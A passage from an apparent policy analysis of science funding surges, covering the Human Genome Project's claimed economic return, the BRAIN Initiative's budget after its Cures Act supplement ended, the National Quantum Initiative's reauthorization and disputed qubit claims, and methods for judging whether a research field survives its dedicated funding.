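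Smaller laboratories could no longer produce sequence on a scale that mattered. If a group had spent years mapping one region of a chromosome, that skill also became much less valuable once anyone could download the region. In return, the group got data that it could not have afforded to produce. This favored laboratories with a biological question to answer over those whose main strength was sequencing. Without the daily release rule, the large centers would have had both the machines and the first look at the results.

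### Whether sequencing needed the project

In *A Project Justified by Its Public Relations Value*, the biologist David Baltimore argued against a central project. Scientists already had the techniques, he wrote, and each laboratory could apply them as it saw fit, starting with important DNA such as genes. Genomics would still have existed under this plan, because geneticists wanted the information and drug companies had reasons to pay for it. But separate laboratories would have had less reason to develop machines for reading billions of bases, and they would probably have produced many partial sequences of uneven quality.

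Celera Genomics, a private company led by Craig Venter, offers a second example of how genomics might have developed without the project. It set out to sequence the human genome faster and sell access to its data, and in June 2000 it announced a rough draft on the same day as the public project. Investors took the business seriously. The Washington Times (2000) reported that shares in Celera's parent company, PE Corp., rose 24% after Celera announced progress that April, then fell 23% after critical remarks by Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project.

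Celera is poor evidence that companies would have done the same work without public money. It could download the public project's data every day, and its parent company made the Perkin-Elmer 3700, whose design drew partly on DOE-funded research. Competition probably also sped up the public project, so Celera deserves some credit for the early finish.

Sequencing now has customers well beyond the American government. In 2025 a JP Morgan analyst estimated that about 25% of the business of Illumina, a leading maker of sequencing machines, depended on US government and academic spending, according to GenomeWeb's *NIH Funding Cut by 40 Percent in Trump Admin's FY2026 Budget Proposal*. Much of the fall in sequencing costs came after the project ended in 2003, when companies introduced new kinds of machines. The project most likely produced the human sequence some years earlier than it would otherwise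 have appeared and made later progress easier, but it wasn't responsible for everything that followed. The clearest effect of the project itself was to make the sequence public, since the business of Celera, a private competitor, depended on restricting access.

### The $796 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the project's value comes from Battelle's *Economic Impact of the Human Genome Project* (2011), which calculated that genome sequencing and the research and industry connected with it generated $796 billion of economic output and 3.8 million job-years (one job for one year) between 1988 and 2010. A summary by Gitlin, a policy analyst at the genome institute, gives the return as $141 for every dollar. That ratio uses the project's cost in 2010 prices, $5.6 billion, instead of the $3.8 billion the government actually paid.

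Battelle, a research organization, used an input-output model, which follows spending from one business to the next. Suppose a genomics company buys a $10 million machine, the manufacturer spends $4 million of that on parts, and the parts maker spends $1.6 million on metal and electronics. If each supplier passes on 40% of what it receives, the total output in the model from the one purchase is about $16.7 million. Battelle applied this kind of calculation to government spending and to spending by companies that use genomic knowledge.

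The result measures economic activity connected to genomics, not the project's benefit. To measure the benefit, an economist would have to subtract what the same workers and money would have produced elsewhere, and the output of genomics companies that would have grown without the project. If those companies would have reached the same size three years later without it, the project deserves credit for only about three years of their growth. The estimate also provides little information about health. *The Human Genome Project Is Responsible for Eleventy Gajillion Dollars of Economic Activity* (Mike the Mad Biologist, 2013) quotes the Chicago economist Robert Topel, who told *Nature* that the question was what health benefits people had received and would receive.

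The sponsors of both reports had an interest in a high estimate. The foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold sequencing tools, commissioned the 2011 report. United for Medical Research (2013), a group that campaigns for a larger NIH budget, published Battelle's update, which estimated $965 billion of output from 1988 to 2012. The update counted $14.5 billion of federal genomics spending, including money spent after the project ended, so each dollar appears to have produced about $67, less than half the earlier figure. The two reports give very different returns for much the same activity because they count different public spending.

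President Obama used the first estimate in his 2013 State of the Union address to argue for investment in science (*Did the human genome project really have a trillion dollar impact?*, 2013). Two months later he announced $100 million for the BRAIN Initiative, and the promise of similar returns was part of the case for it, according to The Scientist's *The Payoff of Big Science*.

### The institute in 2025 and 2026

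NHGRI came close to losing its independence in 2025. The government let the term of its longtime director, Eric Green, expire in March, and in April it began laying off dozens of staff, including the acting director. A draft budget for FY2026 proposed folding the institute into a new one for general medical sciences and cutting funding for the whole NIH by about 40%. Congress rejected both the merger and the cut, as NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped under Trump* (2026) explains.

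Congress gave the institute $663.2 million for FY2026, according to Hutter, who was then its acting director. That is 1.4% of the NIH budget, about the same share that the genome project had in 2003, although the two figures may not cover the same work. The president's request for FY2027 would cut the institute's budget by 6.5%, to $620 million, but would keep the institute while eliminating other parts of the NIH. In June, a House committee's bill instead proposed $100 million more for the NIH as a whole, according to the Association for Clinical and Translational Science's *News from the Hill* (2026).

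Through early July 2026 the NIH was committing its money about 42 days later than it typically had between 2021 and 2024, even though its budget had been approved. In August the agency named Judy Cho, a geneticist from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, as the institute's permanent director. She had started by the council's September meeting, with Hutter as her deputy.

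## The BRAIN Initiative and the end of its dedicated money

The Human Genome Project left behind an NIH institute with its own budget, but the BRAIN Initiative, which began in FY2014, has never had such an institute. Ten existing institutes and centers, including those for neurological disorders, mental health and aging, run it together, and its regular funding comes through their budgets. For ten years it also received a supplement, which ended with FY2026.

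Other scientists are supposed to use the initiative's tools to understand and eventually treat brain disorders. Its first plan set seven priority areas, and a 2019 update shifted the emphasis from individual cells toward circuits and cures. Grant recipients must share data and attend joint meetings. Much of the payoff was expected in the second decade, once the tools existed, but by then the budget was falling.

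### Two streams of money

The regular money, or base, appears as line items in the ten budgets, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The supplement came from the 21st Century Cures Act, which set each year's amount in advance. The Senate's FY2026 bill split that year's supplement equally between the neurology and mental health institutes, according to FABBS's *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025).

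The yearly amounts varied widely, and about 30% of the $1.5 billion supplement arrived in FY2023. The table's last row assumes that Congress keeps the base at its FY2026 level.

| Fiscal year | Base | Supplement | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million | |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million | +10% |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million | −41% |
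| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million | −20% |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million | +34% |
| 2027, with a level base | $234 million | None | $234 million | −45% |

The figures for 2022 to 2025 come from the NIH. Those for 2026 come from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) and The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The budget grew by a third in 2026, the year before the supplement ended, and nearly all of that increase was the scheduled rise in the supplement.

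### How the supplement displaced the base

In FY2023 the supplement rose by $298 million and Congress cut the base by $238 million, so four out of every five new dollars replaced money the program already had. Members of Congress who write spending bills work within a fixed total, and they knew BRAIN's supplement was about to triple. They could take $238 million out of the base, spend it on something else and still give the program a 10% increase. That was probably their motive, though it is not documented.

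The cut had a reasonable defense. If Congress had left the base alone, BRAIN's budget would have jumped by almost half in one year, to $918 million, and then fallen by $278 million the next. Cutting the base in the year of the large supplement and restoring it afterwards would have smoothed this out, but Congress never restored it. To hold the total at $680 million in FY2024, Congress would have had to more than double the base, from $230 million to $508 million, when there was little new money for the NIH as a whole. *U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year* (Askham, 2025) reports that the Senate asked for enough in the FY2025 negotiations to return the program to its 2023 level, but the final law left this out.

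From FY2023 to FY2026, BRAIN received $1.832 billion from its base and supplement combined, including $908 million of supplement. Had the base stayed at its 2022 level of $468 million, it alone would have supplied $1.872 billion, or $40 million more. BRAIN also entered FY2027 with half the base it had in 2022. The comparison assumes that Congress would otherwise have kept the base at $468 million, which nobody can know. Congress might have cut BRAIN anyway, or the base might never have grown so large without the attention that the Cures Act brought.

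In Askham's article, Cory Miller, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, put the cumulative loss at roughly $1 billion by 2026. The base cut adds up to $948 million over the four years and the shortfall from the 2023 peak to about $890 million, both close to his figure. The shortfall from the peak is a weaker basis for complaint because it counts the end of a one-year spike as a loss.

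The end date had been in the law since 2016, and Alice Luo Clayton, a former adviser to the initiative, told The Transmitter that the end of the money was not a surprise. But few of the people involved could do much to prepare. A laboratory can't save part of a grant for the years after it ends, and the NIH can't save much of its appropriation either. Congress could have rebuilt the initiative's base funding gradually, but each year's increase would have competed with programs whose money was about to run out sooner.

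### What the money built

The program's best-known products are catalogs and tools. A cell atlas sorts the brain's cells into types, largely by which genes each cell uses. Once scientists know what distinguishes a type, they can try to design a viral vector, an altered virus that delivers a gene mainly to those cells. The added gene can make the cells glow when they are active, so scientists can record their activity, or let scientists switch the cells on and off with light. The NIH says it wants to sustain three large projects of this kind: a network of cell atlases, a program to map the connections between neurons, and a collection of tools for reaching particular cell types.

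Weizhe Hong, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, credits these resources with contributing to devices that restore speech and to vectors for gene therapy. He said this in The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding*, just after he and Miller had published a commentary on the program's budget, so he was arguing for funding as well as describing results. Other funders also supported work on the devices and the vectors.

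*The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* tries to measure the effect on one part of the field through funding, citations, social media attention and the popularity of some of the tools. Its citation analysis compares BRAIN-funded papers with the median paper in the field, and a reviewer objected that this is the wrong comparison. If the best fifth of proposals in a field lead to papers with twice the median number of citations, any program that funds only that fifth will look twice as good as the field, even if its money and rules add nothing. A fairer test would compare BRAIN grants with other NIH grants that reviewers rated equally highly.

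A companion paper, *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s impacts in systems and computational neuroscience and team-scale*, looks at the program's grants to teams. Many of the teams won further rounds of funding and published influential papers, which shows that reviewers were satisfied with their progress. It is weaker evidence of whether the work can last without BRAIN, because the study ends in 2023, when the program's budget peaked.

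### Canceled calls and a 38-day deadline

In FY2024 the program kept funding its ongoing grants, so the cut fell on new ones, as it would have at the hypothetical agency. If ongoing grants took $300 million (an invented figure), the money for new grants fell from $380 million to $102 million, or by 73%, while the whole budget fell by 41%.

The NIH canceled several BRAIN calls in May 2024. The Transmitter reported that scientists who had already applied to some of them learned by email that the grants were no longer active and that more recent applications were also unlikely to succeed. They had spent weeks on proposals that would not be funded, whatever their quality. John Ngai, the initiative's director, wrote that it was choosing projects to minimize disruption to the field's momentum. Miller compared the timing to "tripping just before home base". He thought the cuts did the most harm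 to the next step, finding out how the newly identified cells and circuits function in the human brain.

Some scientists responded by lobbying. Miller and his colleagues arranged meetings with local politicians, and the American Brain Coalition, an advocacy group, held briefings where neuroscientists spoke to members of Congress and their staff. These accounts don't show how many laboratories shrank or closed, or how many people left. Tham and colleagues' findings on the effects of funding gaps give reason to expect that some people did leave.

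Calls for applications have continued on a smaller scale. In May 2026 the NIH BRAIN Initiative (2026) posted a $10 million call that closes in October 2027, more than a year later. But on August 31, 2026 the agency invited teams of three to six investigators to study how particular cells and circuits produce behavior, with applications due on October 7. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) counted 38 days and quoted a former grant recipient who called a month "crazy."

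The schedule conflicted with NIH's own instructions. The call, *BRAIN Initiative*, advises applicants to consult program staff at least eight weeks before the deadline, but that date, August 12, fell nearly three weeks before the call appeared. It also warns that an institution applying for the first time may need six weeks or more to register, which is longer than the whole window. A short deadline favors teams that already work together, particularly since this call revived an earlier one and some teams may have had a draft. The same call has further deadlines in June 2027 and June 2028, which limits the damage.

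The call offers up to $8 million a year for as many as five awards. The first could start in July 2027, so the NIH was asking for proposals before it knew whether the program's budget that year would be $234 million or much larger. Agencies often have to do this, but the uncertainty is usually far smaller.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

In March 2026, 150 organizations asked Congress for $468 million for FY2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. This exactly matches the 2022 base, so the request would in effect reverse the 2023 cut. It would raise the budget by 9% over FY2026 and double the base. The Transmitter called it a one-time boost. If Congress granted it for only one year, the sharp drop in funding would come in FY2028 instead.

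The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on June 9 in a 34-to-28 party-line vote, according to Rock-Torcivia's *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (2026). The bill contains no Cures Act money, according to the committee Democrats' summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. It would give the neurology institute $62 million more, which would replace less than a third of the lost supplement even if the institute spent all of it on BRAIN. The budgets of the mental health institute and most others would stay level, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

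The Senate committee released its version on November 16 (KFF, *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*, 2026). It proposes $500 million more for the NIH (AIBS, *Latest Public Policy Report*, 2026). Restoring BRAIN's old base would take almost half of that increase. A larger NIH budget doesn't guarantee BRAIN a large increase. In FY2026, Congress gave the NIH $415 million more but raised BRAIN's base by $4 million.

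The Senate Appropriations Committee also responded to complaints about deadlines. Its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* directs agencies to give applicants at least 60 days for most calls where practicable, and to publish a list of the calls planned for the next six months.

At the end of November, the two chambers had not agreed. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that a continuing resolution was funding the agencies until December 11. Many Democrats wanted to extend it until the new year, when they would control both chambers. BRAIN's budget might therefore remain unsettled well into the fiscal year it is meant to cover.

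### What is likely to last

The program will probably continue. The NIH says it will fund BRAIN research for as long as Congress provides the base, and Congress has kept the base at $230 million or slightly more for four years. At $234 million the program would be about a third of its 2023 size, though still more than twice the $100 million that President Obama announced at the start. Neuroscience as a whole is in less danger, because it existed long before the initiative and scientists who lose BRAIN grants can still apply to the same ten institutes for ordinary ones.

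Tools that a single laboratory can use cheaply are the most likely to stay in use after the dedicated money ends. Once a viral vector works, a scientist with one R01 grant can use it, much as a geneticist can download the human genome. Atlases also remain useful after the teams that made them disband, if someone pays to keep the data available and up to date. Large projects are more vulnerable to the loss of funding. Mapping the brain's connections in detail, for example, takes instruments and teams that one project grant can't support, and few other funders are ready to take over work on that scale.

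A February 2026 notice gives an early sign of what may happen to shared infrastructure. In *BRAIN Initiative* (2026), the NIH listed the initiative's databases and their links with AI as a "highlighted topic" instead of issuing a call for proposals, and directed scientists to its general announcements. The listing reserves no money, so a proposal to maintain a brain database has to compete with proposals for new experiments.

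## The National Quantum Initiative as a test still running

The BRAIN Initiative's supplement stopped on the date Congress had set. The main authorizations for the National Quantum Initiative were also due to expire, on September 30, 2023, but the government kept funding quantum research at about the same level. The outcome of this surge is therefore still unknown.

### Spending after the authorizations expired

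The 2018 act authorized up to $255 million a year for three agencies, or about $1.3 billion over five years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could receive up to $80 million a year. The NSF could spend up to $10 million a year on each of up to five university centers, and the Department of Energy could spend up to $25 million a year on each of up to five larger ones.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Quantum Initiative Supplement to the President's FY 2025 Budget* (2024) reports much higher agency spending than this, but its totals also cover defense, NASA and research that agencies would have funded without the act.

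| Fiscal year | Federal quantum research | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $456 million | Actual spending |
| 2020 | $690 million | Actual spending |
| 2021 | $851 million | Actual spending |
| 2022 | $1,041 million | Actual spending |
| 2023 | $1,036 million | Actual spending |
| 2024 | $1,006 million | Enacted budget |
| 2025 | $998 million | President's request |

Spending over the first five years totaled $4.1 billion. If it had stayed at its FY2019 level, the total would have been $2.3 billion, so the growth paid for at most $1.8 billion of new research. Annual spending leveled off after FY2022, and inflation reduced what it could buy.

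As with nanotechnology, agencies decide what to count. HPCwire's *NSTC Issues New Report on US Quantum Sciences Funding and Priorities* (January 2023) gave the official FY2022 figure as $918 million, 12% below the later official figure. The act requires an annual report, but in July 2026 the newest one on the National Quantum Initiative's *QIS Budget* page was from December 2024, so the official series lacks actual totals for FY2024 and later.

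The Department of Energy had $245 million for quantum research in FY2023, and $125 million of it went to its five centers, according to Federal Budget IQ (2023). The president's FY2026 request included $231 million for quantum research at the NSF.

Spending continued because Congress kept appropriating money, as it had for nanotechnology. Also, only part of the act expired. The offices and committees that coordinate the program remain in law until December 21, 2029, according to *Led by Young and Cantwell, National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act Unanimously Passes* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026).

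The centers have survived too. In November 2025 the Department of Energy renewed its five centers, at the Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermi, Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge laboratories, with $625 million over five years. In August 2026 the National Science Foundation announced more than $290 million for eight institutes, five existing and three new (*Eight NSF research institutes to propel U.S. quantum science with $290M investment*). The institute led by the University of Illinois will get $37.5 million over five years.

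### The reauthorization bills

Congress has been trying to renew the act for several years. A House bill would have authorized $1.8 billion for 2025 to 2029, according to The Quantum Insider's *Congressional Budget Office Reviews $1.8 Billion, 5-Year National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act* (2024), but it never became law. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced the current Senate bill, S. 3597, in January 2026. The Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on April 14 with seven amendments. The House Science Committee approved its own bill, H.R. 8462, on April 29.

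The Senate bill would authorize less new money than its list of programs suggests. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would authorize $85 million a year for NIST through FY2030, but the first two years' money would come from sums that Congress has already authorized. Three new NIST centers could each receive up to $18 million a year, also from sums already authorized. NASA could spend up to $25 million a year from its existing budget. The bill would raise the limit on NSF centers from five to ten. It sets no sums for the Department of Energy, whose centers are the largest.

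The Senate bill would extend the initiative to 2034 and the House bill to 2032, according to a comparison by Quantum Computing Report. The House bill would also set up a quantum manufacturing program at the Department of Energy. Only the Senate bill would abolish the National Nanotechnology Program, 180 days after becoming law. Its facilities would move to other programs, so laboratories might keep their microscopes even though the law would no longer provide for a nanotechnology program.

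On September 25 the White House official in charge of quantum policy still hoped that a bill would eventually reach the president, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Draft New Quantum Sensing, Networking Plans*. By early December Congress had little time left to pass one (The Ritz Herald, *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, 2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

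The executive branch has gone ahead with new quantum funding without a new act, and much of the money is for companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give nine quantum firms $2.013 billion in exchange for minority stakes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Commerce Finalizes $100M CHIPS Award to Atom Computing* (2026). The letters are only plans, but the total is about twice what the government reported spending on quantum research in a year. The department completed a $100 million award to Atom Computing in November.

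### Signs of the usual responses

The president's FY2026 request gave physicists a strong reason to relabel their work as quantum research. It would have kept the NSF's quantum funding flat while cutting deeply elsewhere, according to *Quantum Information Science Landscape 2025* (2025), a University of South Carolina guide to federal quantum funding. Nanotechnology was among the areas it would have cut, and a scientist who studies electrons in nanometer-sized devices could describe the work as either nanotechnology or quantum research. Scientists often write proposals before they know whether Congress will follow a request.

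The label is also broad enough to make this easy. The National Science and Technology Council's categories include quantum methods for advancing other sciences and post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes that ordinary computers can run but quantum computers should be unable to break. NIST's list of recent quantum achievements includes atomic clocks, a pressure standard and a more efficient refrigerator. All three are useful to the field, but NIST was building atomic clocks decades before the initiative, so the list can't show how much of the research is new.

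Representative Zoe Lofgren warned of the opposite danger, MeriTalk reported, saying that the country can't fund only programs with "quantum" in their name because many other disciplines support the field. One amendment to the Senate bill would let the NSF centers study materials science and fabrication as well. This would protect work that quantum devices need, but it would also let more existing research count as quantum.

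The evidence on hiring and degree programs is thinner. At the University of California, Irvine, an institute funded by a $64.7 million private bequest has paid for more than 25 graduate fellowships since 2020, according to New University's *How UCI researchers are navigating federal push for quantum research* (2026). This shows that a university can build up the field partly without federal money. The Senate bill would create a national workforce hub that would start collecting regular data on quantum jobs and training. The bill would also limit its new graduate traineeships to US citizens, although foreign students make up much of the research workforce. During the NIH doubling, laboratories expanded quickly by recruiting abroad, but this may be harder for quantum laboratories.

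The act concentrated some of the funding by design, since it created centers. Five centers received half of the Department of Energy's quantum money in FY2023. This is less worrying than a few investigators collecting many grants, because the centers run expensive equipment for scientists from many institutions. Both bills still set aside help for universities with less federal research money. The Senate bill excludes the 70 universities that spend the most, and the House bill excludes the top 100.

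### Microsoft's topological qubit

The most disputed claim in the field concerns the topological qubit, which Microsoft has pursued for about twenty years. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can hold a blend of 0 and 1, while an ordinary bit holds one or the other. Stray heat or electrical noise can corrupt ordinary qubits. In theory, a topological qubit would store its information jointly in two states, known as Majorana zero modes, at opposite ends of a tiny wire. A disturbance at one end could not easily destroy the information, so a computer would need fewer spare qubits to correct its errors.

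In 2018 a team at Delft University of Technology, led by a physicist who worked for Microsoft, reported strong evidence for these states in *Nature*. The electrical conductance of its wires appeared to settle at exactly the value theory predicted. Two other physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained more of the team's data and found that the paper had left out measurements that didn't fit. The team retracted the paper in 2021. Experts who investigated at the university's request thought the scientists had been carried away by excitement and had not meant to deceive anyone.

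In February 2025 Microsoft announced a chip that it said ran on topological qubits, alongside a paper in *Nature*. The paper described a way to read out a device's state, a capability a topological qubit would need, but acknowledged that the measurement could not by itself show that the state was topological. In a note published with the referees' reports, the journal's editors stated that the results were not evidence of Majorana modes. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, argued that the test Microsoft used to identify topological devices could give different answers depending on the range of data chosen. Microsoft defended the test.

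The company's announcement therefore went beyond its published evidence, and the earlier retraction gave physicists reason to check it closely. The retraction did not visibly hurt the field's funding, since federal quantum spending rose 22% the next year.

### Progress in error correction

Claims about error correction have a stronger basis. The method spreads one unit of information, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits so that the computer can detect and repair errors. Each added qubit can also introduce errors, so adding more lowers the logical qubit's error rate only if the physical qubits are reliable enough.

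Google researchers showed this in a *Nature* paper published online in December 2024. Each time they enlarged the group by one step, the error rate fell by a factor of about 2.14. Their largest group used 101 physical qubits and made an error in about 0.14% of correction cycles. If the same improvement held for ten more steps, the rate would fall about 2,000-fold, to less than one in a million. One logical qubit would then need roughly 1,450 physical qubits, and a useful computer may need hundreds or thousands of logical qubits. The result shows that the method works, but building a useful machine is still a large engineering project.

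Public money helped fund a different route, in which researchers had already run algorithms on 48 logical qubits made from a few hundred trapped atoms. The logical qubits made fewer errors than the unprotected atoms would have. The National Science and Technology Council lists DARPA, the NSF and two other agencies among the work's sponsors.

The newer claims come mostly from companies. IBM reported in October 2026 that it had demonstrated core hardware for error correction and faster ways of identifying errors. It expects to deliver a fault-tolerant system in 2029, meaning one that keeps correcting its errors as it computes.

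### DARPA's benchmarking

DARPA began its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to have government experts check companies' claims. It aims to determine whether any approach can produce a quantum computer by 2033 whose calculations are worth more to its users than the machine costs to build and run.

About 20 companies entered Stage A, received $1 million each and described a concept. Eleven went on to Stage B, a year-long review of their development plans and risks. In Stage C, the government's team tests whether the hardware can be built and run as planned. On October 7, 2026, DARPA moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ, which each use a different kind of qubit, to this last stage, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already reached Stage C through a pilot program. Microsoft's place there means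 DARPA considers its design worth testing, but it doesn't settle the argument about Majorana modes.

Micah Stoutimore, who manages the initiative, said DARPA "increasingly" expects someone to build such a computer by 2033. This forecast carries more weight than a company's because his team has seen rival plans in detail. But Stage C has only begun, and passing Stage B means experts found a plan credible.

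DARPA says the program isn't a competition, but companies and investors treat it as one. IonQ called its selection "a significant vote of confidence" and announced an agreement worth up to $300 million, subject to future appropriations. Less than a week after the selection, the investment site finanzen.at ran *DARPA Just Revealed the 2 Best Quantum Computing Stocks to Buy Now* (2026). *Pentagon Unveils $350 Million In Quantum Computing Initiatives* (Frudd, 2026) puts the new funding for all four selections at about $200 million. That averages $50 million a company, a sixth of the maximum IonQ advertised.

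### What would count as a lasting field

The government and companies have set enough dates to make the outcome checkable.

| By | Would count for a lasting field | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Outside scientists use a fault-tolerant quantum computer for research, as a June 2026 executive order requires | The date passes, or officials loosen the definition to claim success |
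| End of 2029 | DARPA's testers confirm that IBM's promised system works, and Congress renews the coordinating offices | No company has a working system, and the offices close |
| End of 2031 | Most scientists and staff at the eight NSF institutes still have quantum posts after their current awards end | Most posts disappear unless the NSF pays for another round |
| End of 2031 | Federal quantum spending for FY2030 buys at least as much as in FY2022 | It buys much less, and companies have not made up the difference |
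| End of 2033 | DARPA finds a computer worth more than it costs | DARPA finds none, and companies close their quantum laboratories |

Whether the posts last is the most direct evidence of whether the field will survive, because the hardware deadlines test a technology that some of the field doesn't depend on. Scientists will want better clocks and sensors even if no useful quantum computer exists by 2033. Cryptographers also have years of work ahead. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that none of the 24 agencies it had reviewed was fully ready to switch to post-quantum cryptography.

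The Senate bill would make the posts easier to track by requiring NSF centers to report each year on their progress toward supporting themselves. If the bill lapses in January, the NSF could still ask its institutes for the same information, starting before they spend their new grants.

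## How to tell whether a field outlived its funding

People can mean very different things when they say a field outlived its funding. Explainable AI kept its name after DARPA's program closed, while genomics kept an institute with a yearly budget. A funder studying a past surge has to decide what counts as survival, because a field can easily meet a weak standard without meeting a stronger one.

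### From a surviving word to a permanent post

The weakest evidence that a field survived is that people still use its name. It is also the easiest to collect, by counting the papers, grants or job advertisements that contain the name each year. The count rises when scientists relabel old work and falls when they drop a fashionable name but continue the research. A name can also pass from one group to another. Eric Drexler used the word nanotechnology for atomically precise manufacturing. The word spread, but Snodin and his colleague Megan Kinniment, who traced the histories of ten technology fields, judged that atomically precise manufacturing never became self-sustaining.

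Counting all papers on the subject is somewhat better than counting only those that use the field's name. But papers published in the first two or three years after a program closes mostly report work that it funded. Scientific databases also grow every year, so a field's paper count can hold steady while its share of science shrinks.

A field is more likely to have outlived its funding if the people the program funded still work on the topic. An evaluator can take their names from grant records and look up their recent papers. Some will have retired or changed subject, as scientists do in every field, so the share who remain is hard to interpret without knowing the usual rate of departure. Others were working on the topic before the program began and would probably have stayed without it.

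Newcomers who enter without money from the original program are stronger evidence that a field has outlived its funding. Snodin calls a field self-sustaining if it is "capable of attracting the necessary funds and expertise for future work" without depending on a few people or funders. Papers usually acknowledge their funders, so an evaluator can check who paid a newcomer, but the acknowledgments are often incomplete. A newcomer on an NIH grant may also be a student in a laboratory that the original program built.

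The strongest evidence that a field outlived its funding is that universities pay for its permanent posts from their regular budgets, as they do in materials science and biomedical engineering. Staff lists and job advertisements show how many such posts exist, but not what tenured professors study, and they leave out people who moved to industry. New posts also take years to appear, so an early count will make a young field look weaker than it is.

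### A test with a fixed list

An evaluator can combine several of these measures. In a hypothetical example, a foundation spent ten years funding research on the sounds of coral reefs and made its last awards, each for three years, in 2015.

The evaluator lists everyone the program paid before checking who is still active, because starting from the people now in the field would miss those who left. The list has 100 names, and 15 of those people had published on reef sounds before the program.

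The next step is to define the topic, which takes more than a single keyword. Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019), in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community consolidation*, considered keyword searches for a similar purpose and judged that they would miss too many relevant papers and include too many others. They instead followed citations to and from 307 papers, which produced about a million publications. Combining the two methods narrows the search. The evaluator of the reef program counts a paper if its abstract resembles those of the program's papers and it cites several of them, then reads a random sample to see how often this rule is wrong. A search for "reef acoustics" finds 25 of the 100 people still active. The combined rule finds 38, because 13 of them now write about "underwater soundscapes".

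The evaluator also needs a comparison group, here 80 scientists who began studying fish hearing in the same years on ordinary grants. Finally, the evaluator counts papers published from 2022 to 2024, because the last targeted grants ended in 2018 and papers from them could appear until about 2021.

| Group (invented figures) | People | Still publishing on their topic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the program paid | 100 | 38 | 38% |
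| Already studied reef sounds before the program | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Took up reef sounds during the program | 85 | 26 | 31% |
| Took up fish hearing on ordinary grants | 80 | 28 | 35% |

The program kept 31% of the people it brought in, while fish hearing research kept 35% of its recruits without any special program. With groups this small, a gap of four percentage points could easily be chance, so the loss of 62 people out of 100 does not by itself show a collapse.

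The evaluator then finds 60 newcomers, who are not on the list and first published on reef sounds after 2015. Of these, 45 (75%) acknowledge other funders and not the foundation. However, 21 of the 45 work in laboratories that the foundation used to support. The other 24, or 40% of all newcomers, entered with neither the foundation's money nor a place in one of its old laboratories. The field has outlived its funder, although the original laboratories still recruit many of the newcomers.

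Using a different cut-off for similarity, or requiring two papers instead of one, could change the numbers. Evaluators should set these rules before seeing the results and report how much the answer changes under other rules.

### The Sloan Foundation and the microbes in buildings

Hicks and colleagues studied an attempt to create a field. In 2004 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder, began paying for research on the microbes that live in homes, vehicles and water systems. It wanted to bring together microbiologists and building scientists, who had little contact with one another. Over 15 years it gave about $51 million, and half of its grants were for $125,000 or less.

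Hicks and colleagues found 327 publications that the program had funded and used the 307 with a standard digital identifier. The comparison group was 698 prolific authors from the same journals who had no part in the program. For each group they drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together since 1999, and calculated eight measures of it for every year to 2018. If a research community was forming, separate clusters should merge and the chains of coauthors between people should get shorter.

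| Measure | What it describes | Funded authors | Comparison authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | Size of the network | Just over 400 | About 700 |
| Components | Clusters with no chain of coauthors between them | Fewer than 5 | 15 to 20 |
| Giant component coverage | Share of authors in the largest cluster | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Entropy | How evenly authors are spread over separate clusters; zero if all are in one | Close to zero | Close to zero |
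| Diameter | Number of links between the two people furthest apart | Lower than the comparison group's from about 2010, and falling | Above 10 |
| Mean distance | Average number of links between two people | Similar to the comparison group's | Similar to the funded group's |
| Density | Share of all possible pairs who have written together | About 10% from 2012 | Below 2.5% |
| Transitivity | Chance that two coauthors of the same person have also written together | Near 90% in 2012, then lower | About 50% by 2018 |

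Both groups became more connected, but the funded one did so faster and more thoroughly. The result held when Hicks and colleagues randomly rewired 5% of the links to simulate errors in the data, and when they dropped everyone with fewer than 50 papers, in case the funded group had more junior scientists. They concluded that the program had increased collaboration.

Density tends to be higher in small networks, because each person has fewer possible partners. But at a density of 10% among 400 people, the average person has written with about 40 others, and at 2.5% among 700, with about 17, so size can't explain the whole gap. Long author lists may explain some of it, because one paper by 20 people links all 190 pairs among them, which raises density and transitivity even if they never work together again.

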